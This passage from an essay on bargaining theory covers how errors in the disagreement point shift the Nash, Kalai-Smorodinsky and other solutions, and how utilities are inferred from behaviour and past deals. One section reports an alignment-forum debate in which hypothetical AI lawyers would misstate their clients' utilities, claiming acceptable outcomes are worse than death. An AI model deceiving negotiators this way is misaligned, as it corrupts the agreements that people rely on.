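The worse the fallback is for a party, the less its preferences among deals affect the outcome. If C₁ is 200 and C₂ is 100, the compromise has the higher Nash product, at 20,452 against 20,400. If the constants are swapped, the first outcome has the higher product. Zhong and colleagues' egalitarian objective maximises the lowest value, so a common constant doesn't change which outcome it selects, but different constants can. Only the utilitarian sum ranks the outcomes the same way whatever the constants are.

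The obvious remedy is to include "no deal" among the options people compare, which works well when the fallback is tolerable. When the fallback is terrible, everyone always chooses the deal, and the answers show only that the gain from a deal is large. No practical number of comparisons could tell us whether that gain is 100 or 200, the difference that decided the last example. In this case, it is more useful to ask how large a risk of no deal a party would accept, as suggested earlier for the desperate worker.

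### Using rewards in a different environment

We can use a reward function inferred from a long record of someone's behaviour to calculate the value of the fallback only if the rewards remain valid under the fallback. A result about transfer between environments gives reason to doubt that they will.

Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues concerns rewards that depend on a person's current state, her action and the next state. Suppose we learn such rewards in one environment and use them in another, where the probabilities of the possible next states have changed for some actions. Whatever expected rewards we choose for those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them and fits everything we observed in the old one, so our estimates could be wrong by any amount.

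In the earlier example, the bus is late half the time. The commuter's true rewards are 10 and 0, but we can infer only their average, 5, from her behaviour. Suppose residents are negotiating with the bus company. An agreement would preserve the present service, but without one the bus would be on time only one day in ten. All the rewards in this table fit her behaviour equally well.

| Reward if on time | Reward if late | Value of waiting with agreement | Value of waiting without | Gain from agreement |
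|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| 130 | −120 | 5 | −95 | 100 |

The general proof uses the same algebra. For each action, the old odds give one equation for the rewards and the new odds give another. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so we can solve both equations at once, whatever value we choose for the new environment.

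Skalse and colleagues do not discuss bargaining, but their work seems clearly relevant to fallbacks such as a strike. A strike changes the results of many actions. For example, phoning the manager may usually solve a problem in a normal week but almost never do so during a dispute. A reward function that correctly values every possible contract could therefore give the strike an arbitrary value, which would make the gains from every contract wrong by the same amount.

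The fallback may also involve states the person has never been in, such as unemployment for someone who has always had a job. Skalse and colleagues note that if the reachable states in a new environment are very different from those in the environment where the rewards were learned, the learned rewards in the new one depend mostly on the learning algorithm's assumptions. For example, an algorithm that assigns a reward of zero to anything unfamiliar would give unemployment a neutral value.

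Common sense lets us dismiss the fourth row of the table, since nobody thinks commuters prefer late buses. But the first two rows are both reasonable, and they imply gains of 4 and 1.6.

The theorem depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. If we assume that the reward depends only on the current state and the action, the commuter gets 5 for waiting regardless of when the bus comes, and this source of ambiguity disappears. But if the assumption is false because she cares about arriving on time, we will estimate that waiting is still worth 5 under the worse service, when it is worth 1.

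A better solution is to collect other data. The theorem applies to behaviour and to anything else that depends only on the expected value of each action. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of trajectories, because we can ask the commuter to compare a journey when the bus was late with one when it was on time. Observing her on a second route, where the bus is late more often, would also give us the missing equation. For a union, records of how its members behaved in an earlier strike may therefore be more useful than many more years of records from ordinary work.

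### Choosing a fallback and deriving a second one

We could stipulate a disagreement point instead of trying to find out what would happen without a deal. A proposal in an online discussion of AI alignment does this for a negotiation in which a powerful AI system chooses a future on behalf of everyone alive. The disagreement point is that everyone dies. The proposer considers this natural because the likely alternative to an AI system that serves human values is one that kills everybody. Any agreement then has to give each person something at least as good as death.

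That is a weak guarantee for people whom many others dislike. Suppose a notorious person, B, can live well, with a utility of 10, or miserably, with a utility of 1. Each of 25 other people has a utility of 10 if B lives well and 11 if B is miserable. Everyone's utility is zero if they all die. The Nash product is 10²⁵ × 10 if B lives well and 11²⁵ × 1 if B is miserable, which is about 8 per cent larger. So 25 people with a mild wish to see B suffer are enough to make it happen. The proposer recognised this danger and thought the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would handle it better. In this example, that solution would make B miserable with a probability of only about 9 per cent, however many people wanted it.

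The revised proposal bargains twice. Person i's utility may depend on her own experiences, $x_i$, on other people's experiences, $x_{-i}$, and on facts that nobody observes, y. The first round replaces her utility function with

$$(D_iu_i)(x_i,x_{-i},y)=\max_{x'}\,u_i(x_i,x',y)$$

Each person's modified utility function treats other people's experiences as if they were already exactly as she would like, so she has no reason to use her bargaining power to control them. The parties first bargain with these modified utilities, with everyone's death as the fallback. The analyst then calculates how much each person would value the result under her original utility function. Those values become the disagreement point for a second round, in which the parties bargain with their original utilities.

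In the example, the 25 people each have a modified utility of 11 whether or not B suffers. Only B cares about the difference, so the first round lets B live well. B's disagreement utility in the second round is therefore 10, and no agreement can make B miserable. The second round still allows exchanges that benefit both sides. If Alice and Bob each want something in their own life that matters little to them but repels the other, they can agree to give both things up.

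One of the objections other participants raised concerns people whose own experiences involve somebody else. If Alice wants to experience a perfect simulation of Bob suffering, her experiences may include a copy of Bob, and the first round cannot separate the two. The proposer hoped that a more advanced theory could prevent Alice from demanding that other people's minds be run, but did not have such a theory.

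Another objection is that people with very unusual views could block any sensible agreement. Someone who thinks it best for nobody to exist might regard every alternative to extinction as a loss. The proposer had planned to filter out such outliers, but a critic saw no principled way to decide whom to exclude. The second version needs less filtering because it treats other people's experiences as ideal in the first round. For the remaining outliers, the proposer suggested also ignoring their preferences about the unobserved facts. The critic replied that this could not apply to everyone, since something has to determine those facts. The critic added that choosing people by their willingness to accept extinction might single out altruists who worry about extreme suffering.

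The proposer had already acknowledged that people would have reason to misrepresent their utilities, and wanted to give each person an AI lawyer. A third participant replied that the lawyers would have the same reason to lie as their clients. A lawyer could gain by claiming that an acceptable outcome was worse than death for its client, which would remove that outcome from the negotiation. If enough lawyers did this, no agreement would be possible. The participant concluded that in equilibrium there must be some chance of everyone dying, because otherwise the lawyers would exaggerate further. The proposer accepted that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and suggested, among other things, learning from behaviour that predates the AI system.

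The proposer expected a reasonable compromise to be at least as good as a future in which the AI system builds a private utopia for each person. The same participant argued that even that future might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a utilitarian would consider possible. The proposer did not change their view, because few people are utilitarians and the aim was an agreement that nearly everyone could accept.

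I think the second disagreement point is the most useful part of the proposal. The analyst calculates it from the same utility functions as the final gains, so any constant added to a person's utility cancels, and nobody has to observe what happens when the second round fails. The first round, however, requires an estimate of how much worse each person considers everyone dying than any possible agreement, and behaviour offers almost no evidence about this. The estimate also affects each person's influence, because with a fallback this bad, both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give less weight to the other preferences of those who dread it most.

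## How far a wrong disagreement point moves each solution

An analyst can know what will happen without a deal, which is hard enough to find out, and still misjudge how good that would be for one of the parties. Suppose A and B again divide one unit, with utilities s and 1 − s, but their disagreement utilities are now d_A and d_B instead of zero. The egalitarian solution makes the gains s − d_A and 1 − s − d_B equal, so A's share is

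$$s=\frac{1+d_A-d_B}{2}$$

The Nash solution also gives the two parties equal gains, because their gains always add up to 1 − d_A − d_B, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does too, because it gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, and that maximum is 1 − d_A − d_B for both.

An error in one fallback therefore moves the split by half as much. If the analyst overestimates A's fallback by 0.1, A gets 0.05 too much. Overestimating both fallbacks by the same amount leaves the split unchanged, but overestimating one and underestimating the other by 0.1 moves it by 0.1. Deliberately rating every deal a little low for A, to be safe, has the same effect as raising A's fallback. The utilitarian sum is 1 for every split, whatever the fallbacks are.

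### A curved frontier

The three solutions coincide here because each unit of utility that A gains always costs B exactly one. This one-for-one trade no longer holds if A's utility is √s and B's is √(1 − s). The squares of the two utilities then sum to 1, so the efficient outcomes form a quarter circle. With both disagreement utilities at zero, all four solutions choose the even split, which gives each party a utility of about 0.707. We now raise A's disagreement utility to 0.2 and leave B's at zero.

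- Egalitarian: equal gains require $x_2=x_1-0.2$. Putting this into $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$ gives $2x_1^2-0.4x_1-0.96=0$, so $x_1=0.8$.
- Nash: the product $(x_1-0.2)\sqrt{1-x_1^2}$ is largest when $2x_1^2-0.2x_1-1=0$, so $x_1\approx0.759$.
- Kalai-Smorodinsky: A's best-case value is still 1, so its largest gain is 0.8. B's best-case value, with A held at 0.2, is $\sqrt{0.96}\approx0.980$. Setting $(x_1-0.2)/0.8=x_2/0.980$ gives $2.5x_1^2-0.6x_1-0.94=0$, so $x_1\approx0.745$.
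- Utilitarian: the sum does not involve the fallback, so $x_1$ stays at 0.707.

| Solution | A's utility | B's utility | Part of the 0.2 that reaches A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.800 | 0.600 | 46% |
| Nash | 0.759 | 0.651 | 26% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.745 | 0.667 | 19% |
| Utilitarian | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0% |

The egalitarian solution moves furthest because it does not depend on how much utility B loses for each unit A gains. That loss grows as A's utility rises along the curve. For a small gain to A, B loses the same amount at the even split, but a third more than A gains at the egalitarian solution.

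The Nash solution does respond to this cost. Let p be the utility B loses per unit that A gains, p′ the rate at which p rises as A gets more, and g_A A's gain. At the Nash solution, p times A's gain equals B's gain. Differentiating that condition shows that a small error in A's fallback moves A's utility by

$$\Delta x_1\approx\frac{p}{2p+p'g_A}\,\Delta d_A$$

On a straight frontier, p′ is zero and half the error in the disagreement point passes through to the solution, which is the maximum. At the even split on the quarter circle, p is 1 and p′g_A is 2, so a quarter of the error passes through.

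Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a higher fallback reduces both A's gain and A's largest possible gain. At the old solution, A's gain falls by 28 per cent, from 0.707 to 0.507, while its largest possible gain falls by 20 per cent. A's gain as a fraction of the largest possible therefore falls by only about a tenth, so A needs little compensation. This effect disappeared on the straight frontier because B's largest possible gain shrank as much as A's, whereas here it barely changes.

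If the frontier has a corner, the Nash solution can move less than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution rather than more. One example is the set that illustrated Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection, with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1). Raising A's fallback from 0 to 0.2 lifts A's utility from 0.75 to 0.776 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and to 0.8 under the egalitarian one. The Nash solution stays at (0.75, 0.75) until A's fallback passes 0.5. Corners are common in practice, since parties often choose among a handful of contracts and lotteries between them. The Nash solution may then not move at all, even when the error in the fallback is large.

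### The price of ignoring the fallback

The utilitarian solution does not move when the disagreement point is wrong, but only because it can select a deal that gives a party less than its fallback. On the quarter circle, for example, the highest sum is at the even split, where A gets 0.707, even if A's fallback is worth 0.8.

Excluding outcomes that leave anyone below the disagreement point removes some of the stability. The restricted solution does not depend on A's fallback until that fallback reaches 0.707. Beyond that, A gets exactly its fallback, so any further error changes A's utility by the same amount, which is more than under any other solution on the quarter circle.

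Vartiainen (2007) is also concerned that arbitration depends on how the disagreement point is chosen, and proposes deriving a reference point and the compromise together from the feasible set. The compromise is the Nash solution when the reference point is the disagreement point. The reference point is the Nash solution of the reversed problem, in which the parties start from the compromise and minimise utility. An analyst would no longer need to estimate the actual disagreement point, but would need to know how bad the worst outcomes are, which behaviour rarely shows. Because the compromise does not depend on the actual disagreement point, a party may again do better by refusing it.

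### Errors larger than the surplus

On the straight frontier, the surplus is 1 − d_A − d_B, the amount a deal adds to the parties' combined fallbacks. An error larger than the surplus does more than change how the parties split it.

If an analyst underestimates a party's fallback, the calculation can produce a deal that the party should refuse. Suppose A's fallback is really worth 0.6 and B's is worth nothing, so the surplus is 0.4. An analyst who puts A's fallback at 0.1 will propose a share of 0.55 for A. A should turn this down, although a share of 0.8 would have left both parties better off than no deal.

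If the estimate is too high, the disagreement point may lie outside the feasible set, where the solutions are undefined, and software may not detect this. Suppose the true fallbacks are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and the analyst records A's as 0.65. No split can then give both parties their recorded fallbacks. But a program that simply maximises the product of the gains will still return a share of 0.625 for A, because each party's share is then 0.025 below its recorded fallback and the product of two negative gains is positive. B would get 0.375, which is less than B's true fallback of 0.4.

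When the surplus is small, errors in the estimated fallbacks are likely to rule out every deal or lead to one that a party should refuse. Suppose the true fallbacks are 0.45 each, so the surplus is 0.1, and the analyst's two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimates then leave no possible deal about 24 per cent of the time, and lead to a deal that one party should refuse another 36 per cent of the time. If the true fallbacks were 0.2 each, the same errors would cause either failure less than once in 10,000 cases. When the estimates leave no possible deal but both parties have chosen to keep negotiating, the estimates are more likely to be wrong than the parties' judgement that they could gain from a deal.

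When the surplus is small, the fallbacks also largely determine the outcome. If they are worth 0.5 to A and 0.4 to the other party, every deal that both would accept gives A between 0.5 and 0.6. If the analyst misreads A's utility as √s and values A's fallback with the same function, A's Nash share falls by less than 0.001, compared with a sixth of the unit when both fallbacks were zero. An analyst with limited time should focus on estimating the fallbacks when the surplus is small, and on the curvature of the utilities when failing to agree would be ruinous.

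### Axioms about the disagreement point

Nash's axioms mostly concern the feasible set. Researchers later held that set fixed and proposed conditions on how a solution should respond when the disagreement point changes. The table shows which solutions always meet each of five such conditions for two parties, excluding degenerate cases such as a feasible set in which both parties can get their best outcome at once. The utilitarian column is for the version without the restriction.

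| Condition | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party whose fallback improves does not get less | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A party whose fallback improves gets more | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving the disagreement point towards the chosen outcome leaves that outcome the same | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If two disagreement points lead to the same outcome, so does any average of them | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
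| Settling on the basis of the average disagreement point is at least as good for everyone as waiting to learn the true one | No | No | Yes | Yes |

William Thomson introduced the first condition in 1987, and Livne introduced the stricter second one in 1989, according to *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (Rachmilevitch, 2010). The Nash solution fails the second condition because it can stay at a corner when the disagreement point moves.

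Rachmilevitch regards the strict condition as a matter of fairness, since a party with a better outside option has a stronger claim. But a solution that responds to every real improvement in an outside option also responds to improvements inferred by mistake. Rachmilevitch proves that, among solutions that satisfy the condition along with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also satisfies a version of Nash's fourth axiom that applies when the best-case values stay the same. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, keeps the fourth axiom in full and, instead of scale invariance, requires only that adding constants to utilities make no difference. Only the egalitarian solution then satisfies all the axioms. So anyone who insists on the strict condition and accepts the other axioms gets a solution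 that is vulnerable to errors either in best-case values or in scale.

The third condition comes from Peters and van Damme, who used it instead of independence of irrelevant alternatives to derive the Nash solution in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*. It implies that the Nash solution doesn't move if an error in the disagreement point shrinks both parties' gains at the solution by the same percentage. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can move under the same kind of error. Suppose the first player's utility is at most 1 and the second's is at most 1 − x₁/2. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the solution is (0.667, 0.667). Moving the disagreement point halfway to the solution, to (0.333, 0.333), shifts the solution to (0.733, 0.633), because the second player's best-case value falls and the first's does not.

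### When the fallback could be one of two things

The last two conditions are about uncertainty. Suppose the analyst cannot tell whether the fallback is a strike or a return to the old contract. If both would lead to the same compromise, averaging them should lead to that compromise too. Rachmilevitch repeats a counterexample, due to Hans Peters, that uses the feasible set just described. The disagreement points (0, 0) and (1/3, 1/2) both have the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (0.667, 0.667), but their midpoint has the solution (0.679, 0.660). The small discrepancy arises because the best-case values depend on the fallback.

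The Kalai-Rosenthal solution takes each party's maximum over the whole feasible set, including outcomes that others would refuse, so changing the fallback does not change the maxima (Thomson, 2022, *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*). On the quarter circle, raising A's fallback to 0.2 raises A's utility to only 0.739 under this rule. In *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, Chun (2021) uses axioms about uncertainty to derive a family of solutions that includes the Kalai-Rosenthal, Nash and egalitarian solutions.

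The fifth condition, disagreement point concavity, comes from work by Livne and from *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Thomson and Chun, 1990). In an example on the quarter circle, A's fallback is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. The parties can settle now, using the average fallback of 0.2, or wait until they know which it is. The table lists A's utility first. The utilities for waiting are averages over the two cases.

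| Solution | Settle now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.759, 0.651 | 0.761, 0.644 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.745, 0.667 | 0.752, 0.656 |
| Egalitarian | 0.800, 0.600 | 0.793, 0.593 |

Under the egalitarian solution, both parties prefer to settle now. This holds for any convex feasible set, because the average of the two later outcomes is feasible and gives both parties equal gains over the average fallback. The solution for that fallback must therefore be at least as good for both. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, A would rather wait. The differences are small, but they mean that using an average fallback in either formula is not neutral between the parties.

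*Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) considers more pessimistic parties, who judge a solution by the smallest gain it might bring them. Suppose one of the two parties has a fallback of 0.2 and the other has zero, but nobody knows which party has the 0.2. On the quarter circle, each party might gain as little as 0.559 under the Nash solution and 0.545 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, whereas the egalitarian solution guarantees both of them 0.6. Bossert and Peters prove that no alternative to a solution can raise everyone's guaranteed gain if and only if the solution fixes a path for each feasible set, along which all the parties' gains rise together, and follows that path from the disagreement point to the frontier. The egalitarian solution uses a straight path along which the gains are equal.

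### Moving the disagreement point at random

Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, study the average effect of moving the disagreement point a small distance ε in a random direction. In their example, divorcing spouses agree to apply a bargaining solution to everything except a vase, which a court then awards at random. Neither spouse can predict the ruling, but one may still gain on average from going to court.

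Their main example uses Peters's feasible set, with the disagreement point at (0.2, 0.1). The Nash solution is (1, 0.5) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (0.733, 0.633). Under the Nash solution, moving the disagreement point a distance ε in a random direction lowers the first player's utility by about 0.36ε on average and raises the second player's by about half that. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the first player's average loss is 0.115ε². For a move of 0.05, the first player's average loss is about 0.018 under Nash and 0.0003 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

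If we read the random moves as estimation errors, the Nash solution's large apparent bias against the first player depends on where the disagreement point lies. In this set, the Nash solution gives the first player the smaller of 1 + d₁/2 − d₂ and 1. These are equal at (0.2, 0.1), so half of all errors there lower the first player's utility and the other half leave it unchanged. At (0.1, 0.1), small errors move the solution both ways and their effects average out to zero. At (0.3, 0.1), small errors do not move it.

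For an analyst who makes only one estimate, the typical size of the shift matters more than the average shift over many estimates. At (0.2, 0.1), the first player's utility moves up or down by an average of 0.36ε under the Nash solution and 0.32ε under Kalai-Smorodinsky, which are nearly the same. At (0.1, 0.1), the figures are 0.71ε and 0.33ε, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is steadier there.

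Kapeller and Steinerberger then let the spouses return to court as often as they like, until the disagreement point reaches the efficient frontier and becomes the outcome. Starting from (0, 0) in the same set, this process gives the players about 0.60 and 0.63 on average. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them more (0.667), while the Nash solution gives the second player only 0.5. They argue that a fair solution should leave nobody worse off than endless litigation would. They found no case in which Kalai-Smorodinsky fails this test, but have not proved that it never does. The argument assumes that going to court is free, and they acknowledge that in small disputes the cost may outweigh the benefit.

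## Recovering utilities and fallbacks from past bargains

If two parties have bargained before, their old deals are evidence about both their utilities and their fallbacks. A union that won generous contracts may have had a good fallback, or little fear of a strike, or both. To infer utilities and disagreement points from the deals, we assume that the parties followed some bargaining rule, usually Nash's, and look for values that would have led to those deals. But many different combinations of utilities and disagreement points would have led to the same deals.

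### One division, several explanations

In *Learning From a Piece of Pie*, Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer (2011) study two players who divide a pie worth y. If they fail to agree, player 1 receives a payment x₁ and player 2 receives x₂. The analyst sees the pie, the payments and the division, but not the players' utilities.

Applied economists have usually assumed that both utilities are linear. The Nash solution then gives player 1 a share ρ that follows the same formula as the union's share in the earlier example:

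$$\rho=\tfrac12\,(y+x_1-x_2)$$

With a pie of 100 and payments of 20 and 0, player 1 gets 60. If player 1's utility is instead the square root of the money, the share is

$$\rho=\tfrac13y+\tfrac29x_1-\tfrac13x_2+\tfrac29\sqrt{x_1(x_1+3y-3x_2)}$$

or about 55.6. An analyst who saw that share, assumed linear utilities and did not know player 1's payment would infer a payment of 11 instead of 20. An analyst who did know the payments might conclude that the players were not following Nash's solution at all, when the only mistake was the assumption about utility.

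Chiappori and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that, without some restriction on the disagreement point, any record of divisions is consistent with Nash's theory. For any increasing utility functions, the analyst can set each player's disagreement utility equal to the utility of the share that player received. The recorded division is then the only one that leaves neither player below the disagreement point, so it must be the Nash solution. Where the players failed to agree, the analyst can set the disagreement utilities so high that no division could satisfy both. The same argument applies to any rule under which nobody accepts less than the fallback, and it holds even if the analyst knows the utilities.

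People rarely negotiate over nothing, but less extreme cases are also ambiguous. With linear utilities, fallback payments of 20 and 0, 40 and 20, or 60 and 40 all give the first player a share of 60. We can infer the difference between the fallbacks from the division, but not how much the players stood to gain.

### Restrictions that make the theory testable

Chiappori and colleagues add two restrictions. The size of the pie must not affect either player's fallback, and each player must have at least one characteristic that affects neither the other's utility nor the other's fallback. Here the payments x₁ and x₂ meet the second condition. In a wage negotiation, the worker's education might meet it.

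At the Nash solution, as we saw earlier, the ratio of marginal utility to gain is the same for both players. Under the restrictions, this condition becomes

$$R_1(\rho,x_1)=R_2(y-\rho,x_2)$$

where each ratio depends only on that player's own share and characteristic. One consequence is that both players must get part of any increase in the pie. Another concerns compensation. Suppose player 2's payment rises and the pie grows just enough to keep player 1's share the same. Nothing in R₁ has changed, so R₂ must be unchanged too. The necessary growth in the pie can therefore depend on player 2's share and payment, but not on player 1's payment. If it does, the theory is wrong. Conversely, if a smooth record of divisions passes these tests, together with a consistency condition that applies when a player has several such characteristics, some utilities make it a record of Nash bargaining.

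Failed negotiations can also help. The players agree only if the pie exceeds some minimum, and under the restrictions this minimum must be the sum of one share per player, the share that player finds exactly as good as their fallback. Deals that only just happened are therefore better evidence about fallbacks than deals with a large surplus.

### Different utilities, identical deals

Divisions that pass the tests still do not determine the utilities, because they show when the two ratios are equal but not their common value. For example, halving both ratios keeps them equal and amounts to taking the square root of each player's gain. Linear utilities therefore lead to the same divisions as $\sqrt{\rho-x_1}$ for player 1 and $\sqrt{y-\rho-x_2}$ for player 2, whatever the pie and the payments. Chiappori and colleagues prove that there is always a continuum of such alternatives (Proposition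 5).

The difference matters when player 1 bargains with someone new. Against a risk-neutral employer, with the same pie and payments, player 1 would get 60 with the linear utility but 46.7 with the other utility.

One solution is to start from a side whose utility and fallback we know. The employer is a convenient choice, because risk neutrality is more plausible for a firm than for its workers. If the employer is risk neutral and we know its fallback, we can calculate its ratio at every deal, and the worker's ratio must be the same. That ratio is the slope of the logarithm of the worker's gain, so integrating it over a range of shares gives the gain up to a positive multiple, which fixes the curvature of the worker's utility.

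The other solution is to find something that changes a player's fallback but not how the player values a share of the pie. The payments do this if player 1 enjoys 60 equally whether the alternative was 20 or nothing. This condition rules out $\sqrt{\rho-x_1}$, where the value of a share depends on the payment. According to Proposition 6, the divisions then determine each player's utility and disagreement utility up to the same positive affine transformation, which is enough to compute the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

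An earlier version of the paper, Chiappori and Donni's *Learning from a Piece of Pie* (2006), makes an exception for exponential utilities. The 2011 theorem drops the exception, but it is needed. Suppose both players value an amount of money m at $1-e^{-\mu m}$, where μ measures their risk aversion. Player 1's ratio is then

$$R_1=\frac{\mu}{e^{\mu(\rho-x_1)}-1}$$

and player 2's has the same form. The ratios are equal when both players get the same amount above their payments, so player 1's share is again ½(y + x₁ − x₂), whatever μ is. The formula that economists usually derive from linear utilities therefore fits equally risk-averse players just as well. If μ is 0.02, player 1 would get 53 from the risk-neutral employer, not 60.

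Real records are also noisy, so Chiappori and colleagues add a random amount to each player's gain. The two amounts may be correlated, since spouses do not pair up at random, but among negotiations over pies of the same size they must be unrelated to the payments. The spread of divisions then determines both each utility function, up to a positive affine transformation, and how the value of the fallback changes with the payment. Placing the fallback on the same scale as the deals takes further assumptions about the noise, because the constant that was missing when comparing deals is missing here too.

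A convenient statistical model can contain a hidden assumption about utility. Chiappori and colleagues show that a model in which each player's fraction of the pie depends on the payments but not on the pie's size conflicts with treating the payments purely as fallbacks. With linear utilities, a payment of 20 secures 60 per cent of a pie of 100, but only 55 per cent of a pie of 200.

Past deals have one advantage over choices between gambles or delayed payments. If the parties followed Nash's solution, the utilities recovered from their deals are the ones that governed the negotiation, and the analyst need not know whether they feared delay or breakdown. Chiappori and colleagues suggest checking this in the laboratory by comparing people's choices between lotteries with the utilities inferred from their bargains. The comparison could expose cases like Roth and Malouf's, where an analyst could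 mistake a concern for fairness for curvature in the utility function.

### Which rule did the parties follow?

An analyst who does not assume that the parties followed Nash's solution may also be unable to tell which solution they used. Chiappori and colleagues point out that the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions pass the same tests. Under the Nash solution, the parties maximise the sum of the logarithms of their gains, so utilitarians whose utilities equal those logarithms would divide every pie in the same way. The egalitarian solution is a limiting case of maximising this kind of sum. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution generally fails the tests, because a player's best-case value depends on the size of the pie and on the other player's fallback.

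In *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, Chambers and Echenique (2014) reach a similar conclusion for a finite list of divisions among any number of people. They assume that everyone gets nothing without a deal, and that each extra unit is worth less to a person than the one before. If everyone receives something in each division, the same condition determines whether the list fits the Nash, egalitarian or utilitarian solution: whenever one person gets more in one division than in another, everyone does. Suppose two partners once divided 30 into 10 and 20, and later divided 60 into 25 and 35. All three solutions fit these divisions, but none would fit if the partners had divided the 60 into 8 and 52, because the first partner would have received less than before while the second received more.

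The proof constructs utility functions that give everyone the same utility and the same marginal utility at each recorded division. Equal utilities make the division egalitarian. Equal marginal utilities mean that no transfer would raise the sum of utilities, and together the two equalities make the ratios in Nash's condition equal. The same utility functions therefore explain the recorded divisions under all three rules, so even someone who knew the functions completely could not tell which rule the partners used.

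Such a list does little to narrow down the fallbacks either. Chambers and Echenique note that if the shares all rise and fall together, each person's fallback could be any fixed amount below their smallest recorded share.

An analyst who assumes the wrong bargaining rule will usually infer the wrong utilities. Suppose that A received a share $s = 1/4$ of one unit, that B's utility is known to be $1 - s$, and that A's utility has the form $s^\alpha$. Both get zero utility if they fail to agree. The table shows the exponent that each rule implies, and the share A would get if an arbitrator then applied the Nash solution with that exponent.

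| Rule assumed for the past deal | Inferred α | A's share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 33% |
| Nash | 0.33 | 25% |
| Egalitarian or Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.21 | 17% |

If the parties had followed the utilitarian rule, an analyst who assumed Nash's rule would give A a share 8 percentage points too small. An analyst who assumes Nash's rule for both past and future bargains will repeat the old division, even if it was unfair.

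Changes in the fallback can distinguish between the rules, provided they don't change how people value their shares. Suppose two players divide 100 evenly when neither has a fallback, but 60 to 40 when player 1 would otherwise get 20. With linear utilities, the Nash and egalitarian solutions explain both divisions, but the utilitarian solution cannot because it ignores the fallback. The utilitarian solution fits in Chiappori and colleagues' framework only because they allow the fallback payment to affect how players value their shares.

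The egalitarian solution also makes testable predictions, especially if everyone has the same utility function. In an example from Chambers and Echenique, one deal raises the first person from 0 to 5 and the second from 7 to 8. Another raises the first from 1 to 2 and the second from 3 to 8. If both people gained equal utility from each deal, the step from 0 to 5 would be worth as much as the step from 7 to 8, and the step from 1 to 2 would be worth as much as the step from 3 to 8. But the step from 3 to 8 includes the step from 7 to 8, so it must be worth more than the step from 0 to 5, which itself includes the step from 1 to 2. No increasing utility function can therefore satisfy both conditions.

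### A test with observed fallbacks

Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011), in *Nash bargained consumption decisions*, developed a test with households in mind and tried it on 116 first-year students at the University of Leuven, whose fallbacks they could observe. Each student first spent nine different budgets on a drink and a snack. The students then formed random pairs, and each pair spent its combined budgets, plus 10 extra tokens, at the same prices. If either member rejected a joint decision, both would keep what they had chosen alone. The students knew they would receive the food and drink from one of their decisions.

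Cherchye and colleagues analysed the 48 pairs that agreed every time. They tested whether any increasing, concave utilities could explain a pair's choices as Nash bargaining, and compared this with the weaker hypothesis that the pair chose efficiently. The test can allow for small mistakes by shrinking the bundles with which it compares each choice. The researchers also ran it on random choices to see how often it would reject them. They report ranges because they could only bound the exact Nash result.

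| Slack allowed | Pairs that fit Nash | Pairs that fit efficiency | Random choices that fail Nash | Random choices that fail efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25–27% | 77% | 100% | 84% |
| 5% | 75% | 96% | 100% | 66% |
| 10% | 92% | 96% | 96–98% | 44% |

The low figure in the first row is weaker evidence against Nash bargaining than it seems, because 22 per cent of the students were not perfectly consistent even when they chose alone. With 10 per cent slack, nearly all the pairs fit Nash bargaining, while random choices almost never do. This is good evidence that Nash's solution describes the choices better than efficiency alone. It is weaker evidence that Nash's solution describes them better than its rivals, because the experiment did not test the egalitarian or Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, and the sample leaves out the ten pairs that sometimes failed to agree.

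Nash bargaining is harder to test in real households because surveys usually record what a couple buys, not who consumes it, and nobody observes what each spouse would consume without an agreement. If the fallbacks are unrestricted, the Nash test becomes the efficiency test, much as in Proposition 1. Cherchye and colleagues show that the Nash test is somewhat stricter if the fallbacks stay constant over the period studied, or if the analyst knows the income each spouse would have without an agreement. Divorce law might help the analyst estimate that income.

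Current earnings are a poor proxy for a spouse's fallback. *Bargaining Power in Marriage* points out that a wife who does no paid work while married might take a job after a divorce. In that case, her fallback depends on the wage she could earn, even though her current earnings are zero.

### What wages reveal about the assumed fallback

Labour economists often use a weighted Nash solution to model wages. If a worker produces p and has a fallback worth Ω, the wage is

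$$w=\varphi p+(1-\varphi)\Omega$$

where φ, the worker's bargaining power, is the fraction of the surplus that goes to the worker. Most such models take unemployment as the fallback, so higher unemployment benefits should raise the wages of people who have jobs.

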